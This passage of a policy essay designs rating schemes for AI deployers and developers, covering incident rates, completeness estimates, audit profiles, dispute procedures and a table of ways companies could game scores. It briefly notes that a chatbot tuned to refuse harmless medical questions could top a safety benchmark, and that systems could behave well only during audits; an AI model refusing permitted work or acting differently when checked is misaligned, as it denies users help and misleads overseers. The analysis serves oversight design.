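Another weakness of AILuminate is that it measures only whether answers are unsafe, so a chatbot that refused every request could get the top grade. MLCommons considers such a chatbot an unlikely exception, but a developer could still improve its score by making its model refuse many harmless medical questions.

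### When a rating should expire

Developers release new frontier models every few months. If a developer released one every three months, an audit finished in January would be older than three of its models by the end of October. Illinois requires a new transparency report for each new model but not a new audit. A rating based on the audit would still stay current much longer than a rating of the model itself, because the audit mostly covers the company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models.

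A model's safety can also change without a new release. The developer might loosen a filter, let the model use a new tool or send some customers to a cheaper version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes significantly. They propose reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitoring the public service continuously.

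An auditor needs to check that the public is using the version it tested. It could send both versions the same kinds of questions and compare the answers. Suppose the audited version gave unsafe answers to 1 percent of questions. If the public version is the same, 1,000 new questions of the same kind should produce about 10 unsafe answers, give or take 3. Twenty would be strong evidence that something had changed. The auditor would need to send the questions from ordinary accounts, so the developer couldn't give it a safer version. It would also need to keep writing new questions, because the developer could record the old ones.

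There is no agreement yet on how big a change to an AI system should end its rating. MLCommons has the strictest rule, under which any change that affects how a system produces its answers makes it a different system. That rule is right for a benchmark, but if a regulator applied it to ratings, most would expire within days. A developer might also delay fixing a dangerous flaw to keep its rating. A regulator could avoid this by letting the rating stand provisionally after a safety fix while an auditor retests the system.

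## A worked design for rating AI deployers and developers

The table compares systems that already rate companies or record the harm they do.

| System | Evidence | Denominator | Tested against later harm? | Route of correction | Known gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking scores | Roadside violations, crash reports | Inspections, or vehicles adjusted for mileage | Yes; useful for groups, poor for single small carriers | DataQs, with three reviews by the state | New identities, false driving logs |
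| AI Safety Index | Documents, a survey, news | None | No | An email address | Pledges signed but not kept |
| Automated-vehicle crash reports | Companies' own reports | None required | No | Companies update their own reports | Incomplete accounts of crashes |
| California and New York incident laws | Companies' own reports | None | No | California lets developers amend reports | None known yet |
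| News databases | Press reports | None | No | Editors decide | None known, but counts follow press attention |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Auditors' examinations | None | Not yet possible | The developer can publish a reply | None yet, but developers can weaken the frameworks that auditors check |

Trucking is the only case in which researchers have compared companies' scores with the harm the companies later did. It also has the most documented gaming of scores, probably because money has depended on the scores for years and researchers have looked for gaming.

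### Where trucking is a poor guide

Shrinkage doesn't work for frontier developers because it depends on knowing how widely companies' true rates vary, and nine companies are too few to estimate that variation well.

AI models also change quickly. FMCSA counts two years of records, but two years of a developer's records would mostly describe models its customers had stopped using.

The usual margin of error assumes that incidents happen independently, as most truck crashes do. It would be far too narrow if a bad update to one model caused failures at thousands of deployers at once.

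The worst AI harms are also too rare to count. An average truck would go 470 years between fatal crashes, according to the National Academies. But there are so many trucks that crashes involving large trucks and buses killed about 4,100 people a year from 2009 to 2012, GAO reported. Researchers therefore have plenty of data on fatal crashes, but no comparable data on AI catastrophes.

### Why one rating is not enough

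These differences suggest rating the many deployers by incident rate and the few developers by audit profile. Neither method would work for both groups. Auditing 10,000 deployers would cost at least $3 billion a year, even with the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. A rate of catastrophes would be zero for every developer, so it could not distinguish between them.

A company should get an incident rate if its likely harms are common enough to count, a profile if it could cause harms that are too rare to count, and both if both are true. This rule does not quite separate deployers from developers. A power company that uses AI to help run its grid is a deployer, but the failure that matters most could black out a city the first time it happens, so the company needs an audit. A developer that runs a popular chatbot has more than enough sessions for an incident rate.

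### What to count

A regulator has to define the rate before collecting any data. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) proposes a standard question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period. For clinics, the question might be, "Among sessions in which a patient asks a clinic's chatbot about medication, how many lead to an injury each year?" Chatbots that only book appointments would be in a different group, with a different average.

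Their case study shows why the unit of counting matters. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many conversations, so the estimated number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Entries rose sixfold and estimated cases at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure shows whether a typical conversation became more dangerous. Counting one incident per cause and victim would at least stop a single entry from representing thousands of people.

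Severity needs only three classes:

- A near miss is a failure that someone catches before it does harm. It stays out of the score, so that companies have no reason to hide it.
- A harm is an injury that needs treatment, or a comparable financial loss. These incidents make up the rate.
- A grave harm is a death or permanent injury. It counts in the rate like any other harm, but each one also leads to an investigation, whatever the company's score.

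FMCSA instead adds up severity points. Doing that here would make the margin of error harder to calculate, because the simple formula works only for counts of incidents. The design leaves out near misses because a deployer decides for itself which ones to log, whereas inspectors record trucking violations. This does lose data, and trucking relies on violations because crashes are rare. A regulator could later add near misses that auditors find in randomly chosen sessions, since the company doesn't control which sessions are checked.

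The denominator is the number of sessions, which the regulator checks against the developer's billing records. Incidents should count from the day they happened. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases usually record the date of the report, which can be months later, and proposes estimating how many incidents have not been reported yet. Waiting 90 days before calculating each score would be simpler, but the score would always be three months out of date.

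### Estimating what companies leave out

Deployers won't report everything. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* that hospitals had failed to record half of the harm to Medicare patients that federal reviewers identified, often because they defined harm narrowly. An earlier HHS OIG review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the systems captured only 14 percent. Hospitals also failed to report events they had recorded and were legally required to report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found 15 such events in its sample, of which hospitals had reported five to a government body.

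A regulator can estimate how many incidents a deployer doesn't report by having an auditor make a second list. Suppose the auditor finds 50 incidents, 20 of which the deployer had already reported. The deployer's reports are then about 40 percent complete. If it reported 100 incidents in all, the true number is about 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250.

Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, tried this method on workplace deaths in Norway. Labor inspectors had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists, so the estimate was 171 × 141 ÷ 98 = 246. Combining four registers also gave 246 different deaths. The exact match is partly luck, because pairing the inspectors' list with a welfare agency's gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may have been missing from all four registers. Still, both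 estimates were probably much closer to the truth than the inspectors' 171.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that the auditor is no more likely to find an incident the deployer reported than one it left out. That will often be false, because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose a deployer has 100 obvious incidents and 200 subtle ones, and reports 80 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones. The auditor finds 40 obvious incidents, 32 of which the deployer reported, and 20 subtle ones, 2 of which the deployer reported. The estimate is 100 × 60 ÷ 34, or about 176, although the true number is 300.

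*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of similar studies, recommends using at least three lists, because researchers need an extra list to check whether the others are independent. For chatbots, the third list could come from customer complaints or insurance claims.

An auditor could also read a random sample of sessions, which would remove much of the problem. But if 250 incidents are spread over five million sessions, the auditor would have to read about a million to find 50. Software will have to do most of the searching, and it should be different from the deployer's, or it will miss the same incidents.

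### An incident rate for deployers

The regulator can now put completeness into the shrinkage formula:

adjusted rate = (a + reported incidents) ÷ (b + completeness × exposure)

A deployer that reports 40 percent of its incidents has, in effect, shown the regulator only 40 percent of its sessions. The constants a and b work as they do for trucking. In this example, exposure is in units of 100,000 sessions, a is 4 and b is 2, so the group average is two incidents per 100,000 sessions. These values and all the deployers and figures in the table are invented.

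| Deployer | Sessions | Reported incidents | Completeness | Reported rate | Adjusted rate | 95% interval | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000,000 | 100 | 40% | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 to 5.7 | Worse than expected |
| B | 1,000,000 | 16 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.0 | As expected |
| C | 400,000 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 2.2 | As expected |
| D | 50,000 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 to 5.2 | Not enough data |

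On reported rates, D looks the most dangerous and A looks about as safe as B. After adjustment, A has more than twice B's rate. (C and D have too few incidents for their own two-list estimates, so the regulator uses an average for the group.)

The formula also removes most of the penalty for careful monitoring. If A improved its monitoring and reported 200 of its 250 incidents, its reported rate would double. But its completeness would rise to 80 percent, so its adjusted rate would be (4 + 200) ÷ (2 + 40) = 4.9, almost the same as before.

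The intervals in the table allow only for chance in the number of incidents. A's completeness is also uncertain, because 20 out of 50 is a small sample and the true figure could easily be anywhere from 28 to 54 percent. Allowing for that widens A's interval to about 3.3 to 6.8, which is still entirely above the average of 2. The regulator should publish this wider interval.

The three possible results follow an approach that the National Academies describe for hospitals. The agency that runs Medicare rates a hospital's outcomes as higher than expected, lower than expected or no different from expected. C has a perfect record but doesn't get the best result, because its interval includes the group average. It would need nearly 80,000 more sessions without an incident to get the best result.

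D gets no score because only 11 percent of it would come from D's own data, and the rest would come from the group average. A sensible minimum for giving a score is that the company's own data determine at least half of it, which happens when completeness × exposure is at least b. C just meets this minimum. Unlike FMCSA's minimum, which requires violations, this one lets a company with no incidents earn a score. A regulator could start with half and set a stricter minimum for more demanding uses.

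If a deployer switches to a new model, the regulator could halve its counts of old incidents and sessions. A's rate would become (4 + 50) ÷ (2 + 10) = 4.5, with a wider interval. The switch wouldn't erase A's bad record, but new results would soon outweigh it.

The regulator should calculate these scores privately for a couple of years before publishing any. It could then check whether deployers with bad scores later have more incidents, counting incidents that auditors find as well as those the companies report. It could also send investigators to deployers with good and bad scores without telling the investigators the scores. According to the National Academies, FMCSA has never directly tested whether carriers with many violations are the ones that operate unsafely, partly because of the cost.

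### What a clean record proves

Suppose a harm has probability p in each session. The chance of no harm in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 sessions without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the company notices only 40 percent of incidents, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.4 × 1,000), or 7.5 in 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects should ask how hard the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

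The rule gives a discouragingly high limit for catastrophes. Suppose six developers have each operated for five years without one. That is 30 developer-years, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 30, or a 10 percent chance per developer per year. At that rate, the six developers together would cause a catastrophe about every 20 months. The true risk could be far lower, but their records are too short to establish that.

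Safety tests have the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds that a model must answer 299 questions without a harmful answer to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is big enough for that, but current tests are several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms. For these harms, a single failure is much more informative than a clean result. For example, when an auditor is trying to tell a model that fails once in 10,000 questions from one that fails half as often, one failure in 520 questions is about 26 times as informative as none.

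Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of questions. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would break 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign did not break a model, that result would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary questions without a failure. The percentages are illustrative, and an auditor would need to measure them for a real campaign. A campaign that broke every model would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

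Developers don't always publish enough for readers to apply the rule of three. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0 percent may not mean zero failures if the developer doesn't say how it rounded. Developers also count differently. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, while OpenAI based one result on repeated attempts at a single task. An audit report should therefore give the number of independent attempts and how the testers chose them.

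### A profile for developers

Audits of developers should produce a set of separate findings and no overall grade. Here is part of a profile for an invented developer, using Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels:

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it test every model for dangerous abilities before release? | Yes | Records of all four releases; the auditor reran some tests | AAL-2 |
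| Did it finish testing before staff used the models widely? | No | Staff used one model for five weeks first | AAL-2 |
| Can it detect its own incidents? | Partly | It found 12 of 20 failures that the auditor planted | AAL-1 |
| Did it keep its published promises? | Mostly | It kept nine of ten | AAL-2 |
| Could a thief steal its models? | Not examined | None | None |

An auditor can also measure completeness by planting failures and counting how many the company detects. This works even at a company with few real incidents, and the auditor doesn't need a second list because it knows how many failures it planted. But detecting 12 of 20 planted failures is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, and planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

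A single grade would let this developer's thorough testing make up for its careless internal use. It would also hide a choice of weights. The Future of Life Institute ranks Meta above Z.ai overall, with Current Harms, where Z.ai does better, counting for one sixth of the total. If that weight were more than about 44 percent and the other five domains shared the rest equally, the published letter grades would put Z.ai ahead. A shop choosing a chatbot for its customers might reasonably use such a weight, but a government worried about catastrophes would not.

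Journalists will probably add up the yeses and publish a ranking anyway. The regulator can't prevent that, but it can avoid giving the ranking official status. It can also set a minimum standard for each question, so that a developer with poor security has to improve it even if its other results are good.

A profile needs a date and a list of the models it covers, and old profiles should stay available, so that readers can see whether a developer is improving. Tracking improvement will be easier in Illinois, where, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years.

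### Dividing responsibility for a failure

California's and New York's laws put duties only on developers, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. But a deployer chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides what it may do. Incident records should therefore name the deployer, the developer and the exact version of the model. Researchers don't always link all three. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, connected each one to the companies that provided and deployed the AI system, but not to the maker of the underlying model. (Adding the model makers did not change its results, which concerned companies' disclosures to investors.)

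An investigator can often find the cause by repeating the conversation. If the model gives the same dangerous answer without the deployer's instructions, the fault is at least partly the developer's. If it does so only with those instructions, the deployer is probably to blame. Sometimes both contributed, and the investigator should record that.

Suppose 300 clinics use the same model, and an update makes it misread doses. In three days, it harms 60 patients at 45 clinics. The developer's profile should show one fault that affected 45 deployers and 60 patients. For each clinic, the regulator could calculate two rates. The total rate would include every incident, because a patient cares about the risk, not who caused it. The clinic's own rate would leave out incidents caused by the faulty update up to one day after the developer warned the clinic. If a clinic kept using the model for two weeks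 after the warning, any incidents it caused after that first day would count in both rates.

The regulator would use the clinic's own rate to decide whom to investigate. It would also have to treat the 60 injuries as a cluster when calculating margins of error, because they are not 60 separate pieces of evidence about how careful the clinics are.

### Correcting the record

DataQs is a good starting point for correcting AI records, but it puts the whole burden of proof on the person who makes the request, and the state makes every decision. A system for AI should differ on both points.

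A company should be able to see every incident in its file and how each one affects its score. If it disputes an incident, the regulator's staff would have 21 days to decide, as under DataQs, and would have to give written reasons. The company could then appeal to a reviewer who works for neither the regulator nor the auditor, and who would have 45 days to decide. If the reviewer missed that deadline, the incident would not count toward the score until the reviewer made a decision.

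Until a dispute was decided, the incident would stay in the score with a visible mark, so that insurers would know the score might change. If the regulator hid disputed incidents instead, companies would have a reason to file hopeless requests. The regulator could also show the score both with and without the disputed incidents. If B disputed four of its 16 incidents, its adjusted rate would be (4 + 16) ÷ 10 = 2.0 with them and (4 + 12) ÷ 10 = 1.6 without them. Once a dispute was decided, the regulator would recalculate the score within days and notify anyone who had downloaded the old one.

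People harmed by AI should have the same rights as the companies to request corrections, because otherwise nearly all corrections would favor the companies. A patient could ask the regulator to add a missing injury or reclassify one that the clinic had logged as a near miss. If B's patients proved four more injuries, its rate would rise to 2.4.

A patient can't be expected to prove what a chatbot said if only the clinic has a copy of the conversation. The clinic could give the patient a reference number for each session, and would have to produce the log. If it had deleted a log that the law required it to keep, the reviewer could accept any plausible account from the patient. This rule would let through a few false claims, but the reference number would at least show that the session took place.

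### Defenses against gaming

Each defense in the table has a cost, and some would cause trouble for honest companies.

| Gaming | Defense | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting again under a new company name | Carry over the record if the owners, staff or customers match | An honest buyer of a failed business may inherit its record |
| Giving an old model a new name | Compare the two models' mistakes on secret questions | The auditor must write and protect the questions |
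| Inflating the number of sessions | Check billing records and sample the sessions | Developers must share customer data |
| Deleting evidence of incidents | Require companies to keep logs, and let auditors search them | Storage, and a risk to customers' privacy |
| Merging several incidents into one | Count one incident per cause and victim | Disputes about what counts as one cause |
| Refusing harmless requests | Publish how often the chatbot refuses ordinary questions | More testing |
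| Behaving well only during audits | Announce the topics but not the dates | More disruption for the company |
| Publishing only the best of many test results | Retest the chosen model with new questions | A second round of testing |
| Hiring a lenient auditor | Assign auditors at random | Few auditors are qualified and free of conflicts |

A deployer that changed its name would have no score at first, because it would be below the data minimum. Having no score is better than having a bad one, so the regulator should check whether a deployer matches an existing one before creating a new record. It could compare owners, addresses and payment accounts, as FMCSA does with new carriers, and also the chatbot's instructions. Two companies are unlikely to write the same 2,000 words of instructions by chance, though both may have bought them from the same supplier. The company should be able to appeal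 before the old record appears under its new name.

A relabeled model is harder to recognize. Comparing files won't reliably catch it, because a tiny amount of extra training changes the file without changing the model much. An auditor could compare the models' mistakes instead. Suppose the old model gets 100 of 10,000 questions wrong. An unrelated model that also gets 100 wrong would share about one of those mistakes if their mistakes were independent. If the "new" model shares 80, it is almost certainly the old one with a different label. Unrelated models would actually share more than one mistake because some questions are hard for all of them, so the auditor would need to test several other models for comparison.

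Billing records would expose a company that invents sessions, but not one that runs a program to chat with its own chatbot. If a session costs one cent, A could double its five million sessions for $50,000 and cut its adjusted rate from 4.7 to 2.5. An auditor who read a few hundred randomly chosen sessions would easily notice that half of them were fake. Deployers that run an open-weight model on their own computers have no bill from a developer, so the regulator would have to rely on sampling and on records of computer use.

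### Who sees what

The regulator should see all the data, including data on companies too small to score. D's two incidents in 50,000 sessions are not enough for a public rating, but they might justify a phone call from the regulator.

Buyers and insurers should see a deployer's result, its interval and the date, but not a percentile. They should see a developer's whole profile. Some buyers will refuse to deal with a company that has no score, which would hurt small deployers. A government can forbid such refusals in its own purchasing but probably can't stop private companies. The government could make refusals less likely by letting an unscored clinic show that it uses a model with a good profile on the developer's standard settings.

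The regulator should never close a business because of its score alone. An investigator should visit first, as one does before FMCSA declares a carrier unfit, and the company should be able to appeal. If a chatbot poses an immediate danger, the regulator could suspend it first and hold the hearing within days.

Private rating companies will copy whatever the regulator publishes. The regulator could let them use its data feed only if they apply corrections promptly.

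### Other proposals

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a score for deciding whether an AI system may operate in a particular setting. The score would cover five dimensions, including risk, control and auditability. The proposal is right to focus on the specific use, since a model may be safe enough for booking appointments but not for prescribing drugs. But it would use a score to decide who may operate, which FMCSA gave up trying to do with roadside data.

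*CORTEX* (2025) proposes a combined risk score for AI systems in use, arguing that AI lacks anything like the standard scores security experts use to rate software flaws. A common severity scale would help classify incidents, but it would not show how often they happen, because the incident databases that motivate the proposal have no denominators.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) is closer to the developer profile. Its index groups existing safety tests under four kinds of risk from the EU's code of practice, and adds reworded questions and more realistic tasks. Unlike most leaderboards, it lets readers look up which tests produced a rating. Because it only tests models, it can't show whether a developer protects them from theft or keeps its promises.

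*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop testing a model. Testers continue until the chance of meeting a failure they haven't seen before is probably below a set limit. An auditor could add that limit to a profile. In its simplest form, the method assumes that test questions come from the same mix as real ones, so the limit is a poor guide to the risk from a criminal who searches for a question that makes the model fail.

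### The case against scoring

Drug regulation gives a serious reason to doubt incident rates. Regulators collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients, but official guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The reports help regulators notice a problem but are a bad way to measure it. If AI deployers' reports are no better, dividing them by sessions and adding a margin of error would make the resulting rate look scientific without making it reliable.

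Audits answer part of this objection, because they measure how many incidents are missing. But that measurement depends on the quality of the audits, and the example with 300 incidents shows that two lists can both miss the same kind of harm. A chatbot's bad advice may injure a patient who never connects the injury with the chatbot, and no log would record the injury. For uses where such unrecorded injuries are common, the regulator should not publish a rate. Mengesha and colleagues similarly decline to give an estimate if the plausible range is wider than a factor of 100.

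They also argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a constant bias cancels out. A regulator could compare each company only with its own past to see whether it is improving, but a hospital choosing between two chatbots needs to know which is safer now. Trends also mislead when a company reports more of its incidents because its monitoring has improved.

Others may object that scores lead to penalties that the data can't support, and US schools offer a warning. From 2002, federal law tied penalties for schools, including possible closure, to students' test results, and many states later began to rate teachers with statistical models whose ratings critics called unstable from year to year. When Congress rewrote the law, it kept the annual tests but dropped the specific federal penalties, as the National Academies recount. AI regulators could start by publishing measurements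 without automatic penalties.

The hardest objection to answer is that scores draw attention to harms that are easy to count. A deployer with a limited budget will work on preventing the injuries counted in its incident rate before it works on preventing a rare failure that no score can detect. Developers may likewise concentrate on the questions in their profiles. Auditors can change some questions every year, but they can't ask about a danger that nobody has thought of.

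A regulator could avoid many of these problems by investigating serious incidents and publishing what it learns, without scoring anyone. That would be cheaper, and companies would learn more about why failures happen. It would not help a clinic choose between two chatbots, or help the regulator decide which of 10,000 deployers to visit first. But investigations don't need exposure data, a completeness estimate or a group average, so a regulator could begin them years before it had a score worth publishing.
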